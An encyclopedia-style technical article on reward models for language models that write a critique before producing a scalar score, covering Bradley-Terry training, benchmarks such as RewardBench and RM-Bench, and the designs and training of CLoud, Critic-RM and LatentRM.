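# Reward models that write a critique before giving a scalar score

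## Scalar scores, written judgments and the idea of combining them

A reward model is a machine-learning model that rates how good a response to a prompt is. Developers of large language models rely on these ratings when no program can check an answer, and they usually build the reward model from a language model. A standard reward model reads a prompt and a response and outputs a single number. Since 2024, researchers have also built reward models that first write a critique of the response's strengths and faults, then compute the number from the prompt, response and critique. These critique-conditioned reward models combine two older ways of judging text by machine, numerical scores and written judgments.

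*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) sorts the uses of reward models by stage. Developers use them to pick the best of several answers while a language model is in use, to filter machine-written training data, or to supply the reward in reinforcement learning. The best-known case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which an optimizer adjusts a language model's parameters so that its responses score higher. The reward model scores these responses in place of human raters, and its errors become part of what the language model learns.

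### Preference pairs and the plain scalar model

The training data consist mostly of preference pairs. A labeler reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better one, and all three are stored with the choice marked. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) also describes variants in which labelers rank four or more responses or mark how strongly they prefer one. A more powerful language model often replaces the labeler. Human annotators disagree with one another, so Lambert and colleagues put the ceiling on accuracy between 60 and 70 percent for several older collections.

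A plain scalar reward model starts from a trained language model. Such a model turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a long list of numbers, the token's hidden state, and a final layer then converts the hidden state into probabilities for the next token. The developer sets that final layer aside and attaches a scoring head, usually one linear layer with a single output. *CRISP* (2026) gives a typical recipe, for models of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters:

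$$r(x,y) = \mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{h}_{\text{last}} + b$$

Here x is the prompt, y the response, h the hidden state at the last real token, w a list of weights and b a constant. The head uses the last token because the network processes text from left to right, so only that position draws on the whole prompt and response. The weights w start at random values, and training adjusts them together with the network underneath. The score has no upper or lower limit.

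A preference pair contains no target number for either response, so training needs a rule that connects two scores with one choice. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives the modern form in two steps. Each item has a positive strength p, and item i beats item j with probability p<sub>i</sub>/(p<sub>i</sub> + p<sub>j</sub>). Writing each strength as the exponential of a score, p = e<sup>r</sup>, then gives

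$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_c)}}{e^{r(x,y_c)} + e^{r(x,y_r)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where y<sub>c</sub> is the chosen response, y<sub>r</sub> the rejected one and σ the logistic function. The Bradley-Terry loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, averaged over the training pairs:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

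Suppose the model gives the chosen response 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and σ(0.8) is about 0.69, so the model assigns a probability of about 0.69 to the recorded preference. The loss for this pair is −ln 0.69, or about 0.37. If the two scores were swapped, the probability would be 0.31 and the loss 1.17. Training raises the chosen score and lowers the rejected one in proportion to the probability assigned to the wrong outcome (0.31 in the first case). A pair that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin therefore hardly changes the model.

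The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same 0.69. Since the two responses in a pair share a prompt, the loss does not fix the general level of scores from one prompt to the next. A score of 1.2 therefore means little without a score for another response to the same prompt.

### Verdicts in words

The other approach keeps the language model's architecture unchanged and has it write its judgment, a method widely known as "LLM-as-a-judge." The prompt contains instructions for judging, the user's question and two answers. In a much-copied version from the chat benchmark MT-Bench, which Lambert reproduces, the model compares the answers in a short explanation and ends with A, B, or C for a tie. With other prompts, the model scores one response at a time, for example from 0 to 10. A small program then extracts the verdict from the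 text.

Some designs use the probability of a verdict token as the judgment. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, train a model to compare the probabilities of "A" and "B" as its first token, and to write out reasoning only when those probabilities leave the choice unclear. All of these designs count here as text-verdict reward models because none has a separate scoring head.

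### How to test a reward model

Most tests of reward models have the same form as the training data, with a prompt and two responses, one of them known to be better. The model is right if it gives the better response the higher score. Its pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs it gets right, and random guessing gives 50 percent.

RewardBench, which Lambert and colleagues released in March 2024, applies this to 2,985 pairs in four categories. Chat (358 pairs) mostly pairs a strong chatbot's answer with a weak one's. Chat Hard (456) contains trick instructions and rejected responses that look polished but answer a slightly different question. Safety (740) contains dangerous requests, where the better response is to refuse, and harmless requests with alarming words, where the better response is to answer. Reasoning (1,431) pairs correct code with buggy code and correct mathematical solutions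 with faulty ones. Studies commonly report the average of the four category scores, so a Chat pair counts on average about four times as much as a Reasoning pair.

RewardBench now leaves little room to tell good models apart. In the comparison that Wu and colleagues published in March 2026, every scalar model scored at least 89 percent on it, and the best reached 95.1. As early as 2024, Frick, Li and colleagues found in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* that among the top reward models, a higher RewardBench score went with worse language models after RLHF. *RewardBench 2*, by Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), has 1,865 prompts, most of them taken from unreleased user conversations. Models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original. Some of that drop comes from the format, because most of the test requires picking one correct response out of four, and guessing gives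 only 25 percent. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) uses the newer version. A RewardBench result from 2024 can still show which of two similarly trained models did better, but it is a poor guide to how good either model is by current standards.

Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) objected in *RM-Bench* that many early tests often took the better response from a stronger language model and the worse one from a weaker model, so a reward model could do well by recognizing the stronger model's style. For chat, code and mathematics, RM-Bench therefore takes both responses from the same model, GPT-4o, and the rejected one contains a subtle error. The test has 129 chat, 441 safety, 529 mathematics and 228 code prompts. Each response comes in three styles (concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting), which gives nine comparisons per prompt. "Easy" comparisons give the correct response the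 more elaborate style, "normal" ones match the styles, and "hard" ones give the wrong response the more elaborate style. In 2024 a leading scalar model averaged 70.1 percent, but on the hard comparisons even leading models scored as low as 46.6 percent, which is worse than guessing.

PPE Correctness is the part of Frick and colleagues' Preference Proxy Evaluations that covers checkable answers. Its 2,555 prompts come from five existing benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (general knowledge), MATH, GPQA (science), MBPP-Plus (programming) and IFEval (exact instructions). One language model answers each prompt 32 times, and a program marks every answer. Frick and colleagues dropped most prompts on which fewer than 10 percent or more than 90 percent of the answers were right, then drew five pairs per prompt, each with one right and one wrong answer. The wrong answers are mistakes a language model made without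 being told to, as it would during training. The best reward model in their 2024 comparison reached 69 percent accuracy.

Pairwise accuracy compares two responses at a time. For a longer list, researchers use Kendall's rank correlation, or Kendall's tau, which is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. Four responses make six pairs. If five are in the right order and one is in the wrong order, tau is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. A perfect ranking gives 1, a reversed ranking gives −1, and a random ranking gives 0 on average.

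Best-of-N evaluation comes closest to actual use. A language model writes N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them all, and only the top one counts. On PPE Correctness, the result is the share of selected answers that are correct. For open-ended requests, Ankner, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models*, used 500 prompts from the ArenaHard benchmark and measured how often a large language model preferred the selected response to one from a fixed opponent. A larger N makes it more likely that the candidates include a good response, but also that one of them gets an inflated score because of a flaw in the reward model. On the programming part of PPE, many reward models picked worse answers once N had grown past a certain point. A model that ranks most pairs correctly can still fail here, since a single bad response with an inflated score can be selected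 over better ones.

### What each kind lacks

A plain scalar model has to score a response in one forward pass, a single run of the text through the network's layers. Ankner and colleagues point out that such a model does not use the layer that produces words, so it cannot work through a problem step by step in writing. Any checking of a long mathematical derivation, for example, has to happen within a fixed number of layers.

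A preference pair records which response won but not why. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) argues that a Bradley-Terry model therefore relies on surface features that happen to correlate with winning. Length is one such feature. Liu and colleagues had an existing 8-billion-parameter reward model score three short explanations of Schrödinger's cat. The correct one, which mentioned quantum superposition, scored 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the explanation wrong but lowered the score only to 4.47, and a longer version of the wrong explanation scored 4.66.

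Written reasoning helps most on hard comparisons. Wu and colleagues compared public models on RM-Bench and found that models giving their verdict in text did better on the hard comparisons, while scalar models did better on the easy ones. Their 8-billion-parameter network scored 80.3 percent on RM-Bench when it answered with its first token and 88.2 percent when it reasoned first. Reasoning first adds hundreds of tokens per judgment. More training data can also close part of the gap. A scalar model of the same size, trained on 20 million annotations, scored 73.4 percent on JudgeBench, a test of factual and logical correctness, while Wu and colleagues' network scored 72.4 percent when it reasoned first.

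Text verdicts have the opposite fault of being coarse. A judge that marks from 1 to 5 assigns a probability to each mark, but the usual procedure keeps only the most likely one. Suppose two responses each have a 60 percent chance of a 4, but the remaining 40 percent goes to a 5 for one and a 1 for the other. Both get a 4, although their average marks are 4.4 and 2.8. *TrustJudge* (2025) proves that this loss of information can occur, and *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) measured its effect. Whole-number marks produced ties on a significant share of the pairs, and averaging over the judge's probabilities ranked many of the tied responses correctly. Using 99 marks instead of 9 sharply reduced the ties, except when the procedure kept only the most likely mark.

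Text verdicts are also hard to fit to preference data. The Bradley-Terry loss is a smooth function of two scores, so each pair gives a gradient that shows which way and how far to move each weight. That gradient can't pass through the sampled words of a written verdict, so developers use reinforcement learning instead. In Wu and colleagues' scheme, a correct verdict gets a reward of 1, a wrong one 0 and a badly formatted one −1, so a slightly wrong verdict and a badly wrong one get the same reward.

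Lee, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End*, trained a scalar model and a text-verdict model from the same 4-billion-parameter model on about 43,000 prompts with ranked responses. On held-out prompts from the same sources, the scalar model reached a Kendall's tau of 0.673 and the text-verdict model 0.588. Ignoring ties, that means they ordered roughly 84 and 79 percent of pairs correctly. The text-verdict model did worse even though its training reward was Kendall's tau itself, a finer signal than right or wrong. Results on unfamiliar data were mixed. The text-verdict model led on RM-Bench, 81.3 percent to 75.7, and trailed slightly on PPE Correctness, 64.0 to 65.8. The comparison is limited because the text-verdict model read all the candidates side by side while the scalar model read one at a time, and each model was trained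 only once. The results still fit the general complaint that scalar models match their training data closely but generalize less well.

Scalar scores and written judgments share few faults, which makes combining them attractive. A combined model can use written reasoning for hard cases and still have a scoring head that preference data can train directly. In May 2024 Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues, in *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques*, added critiques by outside language models to a scalar model's input. That August Ankner and colleagues presented CLoud, which writes its own critique for the scoring head to read. Critic-RM, from the same year, needs no outside teacher because it trains on a filtered selection of its own critiques. There is still no standard name for these models. Wu (2025), in *Sailing by the Stars*, calls them "semi-scalar," while *Teaching Language Models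 to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) classifies CLoud and Critic-RM as generative reward models, a label that most writers use for models that give their verdict as text.

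## How the model turns a response and its critique into a number

Ankner and colleagues write the two stages of a critique-conditioned reward model, first the critique and then the score, as

$$\hat{c} \sim p(\cdot \mid x, y), \qquad \hat{R} = r(x, y, \hat{c})$$

where x is the prompt, y the response, ĉ the critique and R̂ the score. The sign ~ means that the model draws the critique from its own probability distribution over texts. The hat on the c distinguishes a critique that the model wrote itself from one in the training data.

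### One scoring, step by step

Ankner and colleagues' model, CLoud, is one network with two heads. It keeps the layer that produces words as its language head and adds a scoring head. Each head takes the hidden state at a single token as input.

Scoring starts with the prompt and the response in one text. The network processes this text, the language head gives probabilities for the next token, and the program picks a token and appends it. The network then runs again to produce the following token, and so on until the critique ends. The probability of the whole critique is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

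$$p(\hat{c} \mid x, y) = \prod_{t} p(\hat{c}_t \mid x, y, \hat{c}_{<t})$$

The scoring head then converts the hidden state at the end of the full text into a score. A linear head computes **w**<sup>⊤</sup>**h** + b, as in a plain scalar model. The only difference is that **h** comes from the end of the critique rather than the end of the response.

The network processes text from left to right, so the critique can't alter the hidden states at the prompt and the response. It affects the score only through the final position. That position also has access to the response, so the score can disagree with the critique.

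Hugging Face's *Llama3 8B CLoud RM*, the public page for the smaller of the two CLoud models, documents a function that runs both stages and returns the critique with the score. Developers can read the critique that accompanies a score, although it may not be the real reason for the score.

Writing the critique makes scoring slower. A 300-word critique takes roughly 400 runs of the network, each adding one token, while a plain scalar model needs one run. CLoud also writes a critique for every response, even in easy cases. Wu and colleagues' text-verdict model reasons only in unclear cases, which cut its token use by 22.5 percent.

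A plain scalar model always gives the same response the same score. CLoud does so only if the program picks the most probable token at every step. If the program samples tokens at random, the critique and the score change from one run to the next, so some developers average the scores from several critiques.

### A published example

Ankner and colleagues give several complete examples of scoring. In one, taken from the Chat category of RewardBench, a user who has started playing the strategy game *Into the Breach* asks what it means that the game has "perfect information." The preferred response explains that the player knows everything about the enemy's units, abilities and intentions, and contrasts this with games in which a "fog of war" hides part of the map. The rejected response is shorter. It defines perfect information as all players having the same information at the same time, then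 adds remarks on fairness and the game's design.

The 8-billion-parameter CLoud model wrote about 300 words on each response. Both critiques begin by praising a "clear and concise explanation," then criticize the response for not explaining how the game achieves perfect information. The critique of the preferred response also recommends more discussion of how perfect information affects play. The critique of the rejected response describes two of the response's three paragraphs as unnecessary. Neither critique contains a numerical score that the scoring head could copy.

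The preferred response scored 0.0170 and the rejected one −0.0215. The difference is 0.0385, and the logistic function turns this into a preference probability:

$$\sigma(0.0170 - (-0.0215)) = \sigma(0.0385) \approx 0.51$$

The scores are in the right order, but the margin is tiny. The Bradley-Terry loss for this pair is 0.674, compared with 0.693 for two equal scores. The 70-billion-parameter model did little better, with scores of 0.0352 and −0.0153 and a Bradley-Terry probability of about 0.513.

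Pairwise accuracy counts such a pair as fully correct, and Best-of-N would select the right response. But the margin is so small that sampling different critiques might reverse the order. The paper's other example, a mathematics problem, has even smaller margins. Ankner and colleagues picked both examples at random, but two are too few to tell how large the margins usually are. If all margins were this small, the average loss would be close to that of a coin toss.

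The critiques are also less discerning than they look. One calls the rejected response's definition accurate, but the definition is loose, since players who know equally little also have the same information. The two critiques apply different standards. One praises the preferred response for explaining the game's design choice, while the other faults the rejected response for discussing the design, which the user had not asked about.

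### Shared and separate networks

Later models keep the two stages but arrange them differently. *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes Critic-RM, whose structure is close to CLoud's. *MM-RLHF* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same structure in a model that also takes images and video. LatentRM, by Lee and colleagues, differs most from CLoud.

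| Model | Networks | Where the scoring head takes its input | Responses per scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLoud | One, with two heads | End of the critique | One |
| Critic-RM | One, with two heads | Special token after the critique | One |
| MM-RLHF-Reward | One, with two heads | After the critique | One |
| LatentRM | Two, the scorer starting as a copy of the writer | Just before each written mark | A whole list |

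A shared network saves memory, because a linear scoring head adds only a few thousand weights to a network with billions. The program can also, in principle, reuse the hidden states it computed while the model was writing the critique. The drawback is that training for writing and training for scoring change the same weights, so they can conflict. Yu and colleagues note that critique writing benefits from many varied examples, while reward models tend to overfit when trained on the same data more than once.

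Lee and colleagues instead copy the critique writer and replace the copy's language head with a scoring head. This takes memory for two networks, and the scorer has to process the whole text again. In return, each network can adapt to its own task, and the scorer could have a different architecture. LatentRM and CLoud differ in too many other ways for their results to show which arrangement is better.

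### Where the head takes its input

Plain scalar models usually compute the score at the end-of-sequence token, as Lambert describes. The end of the text is also the natural place to score a response and its critique. Critic-RM adds a special token after the critique just for scoring, and the network can then learn to gather the information relevant to the score at that token.

LatentRM's writer produces a more structured text. It lists criteria for the request in order of priority, evaluates each response against them, and then gives each response a mark from 0.0 to 10.0. The scoring head computes its own number for each response from the hidden state at the token just before that response's mark. It therefore has access to all the evaluations and to the marks of responses earlier in the list, but not to the mark of the response it is scoring.

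A head in this position might simply predict the mark that follows. To test this, Lee and colleagues compared the best and worst responses to each held-out prompt. When the written marks ranked the two incorrectly, LatentRM's scoring head often ranked them correctly. The head of a similar model, whose writer had been trained to produce accurate marks, corrected the ranking much less often. The ability to correct written marks therefore seems to depend on training as well as on the head's position.

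### One response or a list

CLoud and Critic-RM score each response separately, so the score doesn't depend on which other responses are present, and a developer can score a single response. However, the model writes each critique without another response to compare against. It may also hold one response to a stricter standard than another, which can distort the comparison between them, as the *Into the Breach* example suggests.

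LatentRM puts all the responses to a prompt into one text, writes one set of evaluations and reads off a score for each response. The instructions encourage the writer to compare responses and quote from them. Lee and colleagues connect the scores to a recorded ranking through the Plackett-Luce model, an extension of the Bradley-Terry model to more than two items. It treats a ranking as a series of choices: the best response from the whole list, then the best of those left, and so on. If s<sub>i</sub> is the score of the response in place i, the probability of the ranking is

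$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \succ \dots \succ y_k) = \prod_{i=1}^{k} \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j=i}^{k} e^{s_j}}$$

Suppose three responses have scores of 2, 1 and 0. The first ranks highest with probability 0.67, and the second then ranks above the third with probability 0.73, so the probability of ranking them in that order is about 0.49. With two responses, the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model.

List scoring also needs fewer calls to the model. *RewardAnything* (2025) compares how the work grows with the number of responses. Scoring eight responses takes eight calls if the model scores them one by one, 28 if it compares every pair, and one if it takes them as a list, although a longer list makes that call longer.

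The drawback of scoring a list of responses together is that a response's score can depend on the other responses and on its position in the list. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) present DeepSeek-GRM, a reward model that gives its verdict as text and can also take lists. They shuffle the responses before sampling each output, partly to counter the effect of position.

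### A scoring head, a written digit or the probability of "Yes"

A language model can also produce a number without a scoring head. DeepSeek-GRM writes whole-number scores from 1 to 10, so two responses of similar quality can easily tie. Summing the scores from several samples gives a finer scale, but each sample requires the model to write another judgment. A scoring head can give two responses scores that differ by only 0.0385 after one critique each, although a difference that small may be mostly noise.

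GenRM, which Wu describes in a survey, uses a different method. The prompt contains a question such as "Is the answer correct?" and the reward is the probability that the model's next token is "Yes." This reward is continuous, and mathematically it is close to the output of a scoring head. A language head gives each token a weighted sum of the hidden state, **u**<sup>⊤</sup>**h**, and makes the token's probability proportional to the exponential of that sum. If only "Yes" and "No" count, then

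$$\frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes}) + P(\text{No})} = \sigma\big((\mathbf{u}_{\text{Yes}} - \mathbf{u}_{\text{No}})^{\top}\mathbf{h}\big)$$

The expression inside σ is a linear score, like **w**<sup>⊤</sup>**h**. The two scores differ in where their weights come from and what data is used to train them. The weights for "Yes" and "No" already carry meaning from the model's original training on text, while those of a scoring head start at random. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists this mismatch between the network's original training and the head's new task among the weaknesses of scalar models.

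The question "Is the answer correct?" also assumes that an answer is either right or wrong, so Yu and colleagues argue that GenRM is hard to apply to subjective requests. A scoring head can be trained using only data on which response people preferred, and its score can keep rising as responses get better, while a probability can't go above 1.

Lee and colleagues compared a scoring head with written marks. They trained one model to write marks, using Kendall's tau as the reward, and trained a scoring head on exactly the same text up to each mark. During one pass through the training data, the head's rankings matched the recorded ones much more closely. Better reasoning can't explain the gap, because both methods used the same reasoning. The head had a finer scale, and it learned from a smooth loss on every score, while the model that wrote marks learned only from a reward for the complete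 text. The experiment does not show which advantage mattered more.

### Why a self-written critique could help at all

The model writes its critique from the prompt and the response alone. It consults no reference answer, search engine or human judge. For anyone who already has the prompt and the response, the critique therefore contains no further information about which response the labeler preferred. Let ℓ be the recorded preference, and let y and ĉ now stand for both responses and both critiques. Then

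$$P(\ell \mid x, y, \hat{c}) = P(\ell \mid x, y)$$

This is a case of the data processing inequality. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) states that if a source W produces data X, and someone computes Y from X, then I(Y;W) ≤ I(X;W), where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. No processing of the data, random or not, can reveal more about the source than the data already did. An ideal scorer would extract everything relevant from the prompt and the response, so the critique would not improve its scores.

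Real scorers have limited computing power. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information relative to a family V of predictors that an observer is able to use. For any input z, the remaining uncertainty about the preference is the lowest average loss that a predictor in the family can reach:

$$H_V(\ell \mid z) = \inf_{f \in V} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f(\ell \mid z)\big]$$

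The value of the critique to this family is H<sub>V</sub>(ℓ | x, y) − H<sub>V</sub>(ℓ | x, y, ĉ). This value is zero if V contains every possible function, but it can be positive if V contains only the functions a network can compute in one pass. Similarly, the product of two large primes determines both primes, but writing them next to it still helps a reader who can't factor it. A wrong critique can also mislead a limited scorer, so a gain is not guaranteed.

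Any gain from writing a critique may come partly from the extra computation. Each token of the critique requires another run through the network, and the model can write down an intermediate result and build on it. A mathematics problem from Ankner and colleagues' examples shows how this could help. It asks for the smallest number that is one less than twice its reciprocal. The preferred response correctly answers −2, and the rejected one answers −1. Twice the reciprocal of −1 is −2, and one less than that is −3, so −1 is wrong. A critique that included this arithmetic would make the result available to the scoring head.

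Neither CLoud model wrote that line. The 8-billion-parameter model's critique recommended checking the solution, then declared −1 the only valid solution. The 70-billion-parameter model's critique called −1 correct. Both models still scored the correct response higher than the incorrect one. The smaller model gave them 0.0027 and −0.0149, and the larger model gave them 0.0193 and 0.0046. The correct ranking can't have come from the critiques' verdicts on the answer. It may have come from the response itself, from other remarks in the critiques or from chance.

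The other possible source of the gain is knowledge the model learned from training on critiques. CLoud learned to write critiques from examples by Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, a model about 50 times the size of the smaller CLoud network. Unlike preference labels, these examples show which faults to look for. In a shared network, learning to write critiques also changes the hidden states that the scoring head uses. A gain from this training might remain if the model skipped the critique when scoring, whereas a gain from extra computation would disappear.

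A critique from another model or a person may contain information that the scorer lacks. Ye and colleagues give the scorer a critique written by another model. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on 170 pairs, accuracy reached about 90 percent when the scoring head received human annotators' critiques instead of the model's own. But the annotators had written their critiques to justify their rankings, and the test measured agreement with the same rankings, so the critiques partly revealed the answer. The model writes its own critiques without seeing those rankings, so 90 percent is a poor guide to the accuracy that better self-written critiques could achieve.

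## Training the critique writer and the scoring head

Preference pairs contain no critiques, so developers must get them elsewhere. Ankner and colleagues used a much larger model to write the critiques for CLoud, while Yu and colleagues had the Critic-RM model write its own and kept a filtered selection. Both methods then train one network to write critiques and turn them into scores.

### The CLoud training data

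Ankner and colleagues took equal numbers of prompts from two public collections, UltraFeedback and UltraInteract, which together cover chat, instruction following and reasoning. They replaced the original responses with two new ones per prompt, written by Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct then picked the better response in each pair, and its choice became the preference label.

The same 405-billion-parameter model also wrote the teacher critiques, one for each response. Its instructions were to assess whether the response was helpful, relevant and concise, and to identify any important information it left out. The model did not need to be polite and was not allowed to give numerical scores.

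This dataset contains no human preferences. If the 405B model overrates long answers, for instance, both its labels and its critiques will favor them, so the two can agree even where both are wrong. The plain scalar models in Ankner and colleagues' comparison were trained on the same labels, so those labels give CLoud no obvious advantage. But because the same model produced the labels and the teacher critiques, the critiques predict the training labels unusually well, probably better than they would predict labels from people. The 405B model was also the judge in the Best-of-N tests on ArenaHard, so a high win rate there partly reflects that model's own preferences.

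### Three training steps

In the first step, the model learns to write critiques by imitating the teacher's. Let c<sup>+</sup> be the critique of the chosen response y<sub>c</sub>, and c<sup>−</sup> the critique of the rejected response y<sub>r</sub>. The language-modeling loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} = -\sum_{t}\log p(c^{+}_t \mid x, y_c, c^{+}_{<t}) \;-\; \sum_{t}\log p(c^{-}_t \mid x, y_r, c^{-}_{<t})$$

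averaged over the training pairs. It is low when the model gives a high probability to each token of the teacher's critique. The scoring head plays no part yet.

In the second step, the fine-tuned model writes a new critique of every response in the dataset to replace the teacher's. The preference labels stay the same.

In the third step, Ankner and colleagues add a scoring head with random starting weights and train the whole network on two losses at once:

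$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLoud}} = -\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_c,\hat{c}^{+}) - r(x,y_r,\hat{c}^{-})\big) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}$$

The first term of the training loss is the Bradley-Terry loss, with the model's own critiques added to the input. The second, weighted by λ, is the language-modeling loss on those critiques.

It may seem pointless to train a model to imitate text that it has just written. Ankner and colleagues include the second term to preserve the ability to write critiques and to keep the network from overfitting to scores alone. A short calculation shows how it does this. Let p<sub>0</sub> be the model that wrote the critiques and p<sub>θ</sub> the model during the third step. If the critiques are ordinary samples from p<sub>0</sub>, the expected loss on one critique is

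$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim p_0}\big[-\log p_\theta(c)\big] = H(p_0) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_0 \,\|\, p_\theta\big)$$

H(p<sub>0</sub>) is the entropy of the original model, which is constant. The second part, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far p<sub>θ</sub> has moved from p<sub>0</sub>. It is zero at the start and positive once the two differ. On average, then, the critique loss only keeps the writer close to p<sub>0</sub> while the preference loss changes the layers that the writer and the scoring head share. But with a single sampled critique per response, the network can still memorize some of the samples.

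Ankner and colleagues tuned the settings separately for each size. The 8-billion-parameter CLoud model did best with a learning rate of 10<sup>−6</sup>, one epoch (one pass through the data) and λ = 5/4. The 70-billion-parameter model used the same learning rate and λ = 3/4, and they trained every 70B model for one epoch. The plain scalar models did best with a learning rate five times higher, and the 8B one did best with two epochs.

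The search over λ covered only 3/4, 1 and 5/4, and the values chosen for the two model sizes were at opposite ends of that range, so it gives little guidance for other models. The right value also depends on whether the code sums or averages the loss over the tokens of a critique. The published formula sums it, and for 400 tokens the sum would be much larger than the Bradley-Terry loss, which starts near 0.69. Many training programs average instead, which gives the same λ a far weaker effect.

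### Why the head should read the model's own critiques

The second step adds a round of text generation over the whole dataset. To test whether this was worthwhile, Ankner and colleagues trained other versions of both models on the teacher critiques throughout. At scoring time, these versions still had to write their own critiques because no teacher was available.

Average accuracy on RewardBench fell by 5.60 percentage points for the 8B model and 3.03 for the 70B model. Accuracy fell in every category at both sizes, except Chat Hard at 70B. When the models picked the best of 16 responses on ArenaHard, the win rate fell by 3.31 points at 8B and 1.56 at 70B.

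These losses are large compared with what CLoud gains from critiques. The 8B model beat a plain scalar model by 4.65 points on RewardBench, so the version trained on teacher critiques scored about one point below the plain model. At 70B, the version trained on teacher critiques kept a higher RewardBench average than the plain model, but in the best-of-16 test it did worse than the plain model at both sizes.

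The likely cause is that the head learns how far to trust a critique from the critiques it reads in training. Suppose a pair of critiques favors the right response 95 percent of the time when the teacher writes them, but only 70 percent of the time when the 8B model does. If the critiques' errors are independent of the other evidence, the best weight to give them is the logarithm of the odds that they are right:

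$$\ln\frac{0.95}{0.05} \approx 2.94 \qquad\qquad \ln\frac{0.70}{0.30} \approx 0.85$$

Suppose the text of the two responses favors response A with log-odds of 1.5, a probability of 0.82, while the model's own critiques favor B. A head trained on teacher critiques computes 1.5 − 2.94 = −1.44 and picks B, giving A a probability of 0.19. A head trained on the model's own critiques computes 1.5 − 0.85 = 0.65 and still picks A, with a probability of 0.66. Both heads receive the same critiques, but the second gives them less weight because it has learned how often such critiques are wrong.

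This explanation also fits the smaller drop at 70B, since a 70B model's critiques are presumably closer in quality to the teacher's. But the experiment does not isolate the effect, because training on teacher critiques throughout changes both terms of the training loss. The language head therefore keeps moving toward the teacher's style during the third step, when it would otherwise stay where it was.

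Zhang and colleagues did the opposite for their image and video model, training the scoring head on reference critiques (teacher forcing) because they expected the model's own critiques to be poor early in training. The reference critiques began as human annotators' reasons for their rankings. These were accurate but too terse to help much as training targets, so the researchers told GPT-4o to expand them without adding new claims.

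The resulting model reached 85 percent accuracy with its own critiques, compared with 75 percent for a version trained only to score. Training on the annotators' terse originals gave 79 percent. So a head trained on other people's critiques can still be useful, but Zhang and colleagues did not train one on the model's own critiques, which might have worked better. Accuracy was also higher when the head read the annotators' critiques at scoring time, but the test can't separate the effect of removing the mismatch between training and scoring critiques from the effect of reading better critiques.

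Other methods also avoid the mismatch. Ye and colleagues give the head an outside model's critiques both in training and in use, so every score depends on that model. *Joint Reward Modeling* (2026), which covers a reward model for images, uses critiques only in training. The network was trained simultaneously to rank and to reproduce critiques that GPT-5 had written for 200,000 samples, with a weight of 0.7 on the language loss. The scoring head takes only the image and the instruction as input, so the model writes nothing when it scores, and the critiques can affect the score only through the shared network's training.

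### Critic-RM's critiques without a teacher

Teacher critiques are expensive to collect, and the developer of the strongest available model has no stronger model to generate them. Yu and colleagues therefore started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model that can already write a passable critique when prompted. Ankner and colleagues started from base models, which have no instruction tuning.

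Most of Critic-RM's preference labels came from public datasets with human judgments on chat, helpfulness, complex instructions and safety. For mathematics, Yu and colleagues had Llama models solve problems from the GSM8K and MATH datasets, then paired correct solutions with incorrect ones. They also generated safety prompts, including harmless requests that sound dangerous, so that the model would not learn to favor refusals.

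Critic-RM's instructions for the critic depend on the kind of request. For mathematics, the critic first solves the problem and then compares its solution with the response. For code, it looks for syntax errors, logical errors and likely crashes. Critic-RM uses the same instructions at scoring time, so scoring a response requires knowing or guessing the kind of request.

The model writes ten critiques of each response at a sampling temperature of 0.9, high enough for them to differ. Each critique comes with a whole-number mark from 1 to 10. These marks help select training data and are separate from the reward, which comes from the scoring head. Yu and colleagues keep a pair only if the average mark of the chosen response is higher than that of the rejected one:

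$$\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} s_i(x,y_c) \;>\; \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} s_i(x,y_r)$$

Two invented pairs show how the filter works.

| Pair | Marks for the chosen response | Mean | Marks for the rejected response | Mean | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8, 7, 8, 6, 7, 8, 7, 9, 7, 8 | 7.5 | 7, 6, 7, 8, 6, 7, 5, 7, 6, 7 | 6.6 | Kept |
| B | 6, 7, 6, 7, 6, 6, 7, 6, 7, 6 | 6.4 | 7, 8, 7, 7, 6, 8, 7, 7, 8, 7 | 7.2 | Dropped |

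The filter accepts or rejects whole pairs, so it can keep poor critiques. It keeps all twenty of pair A's critiques, including one that gave the chosen response a 6 and one that gave the rejected response an 8. It rejects all of pair B's critiques, although a few may have been sound. The filter also rejects tied pairs.

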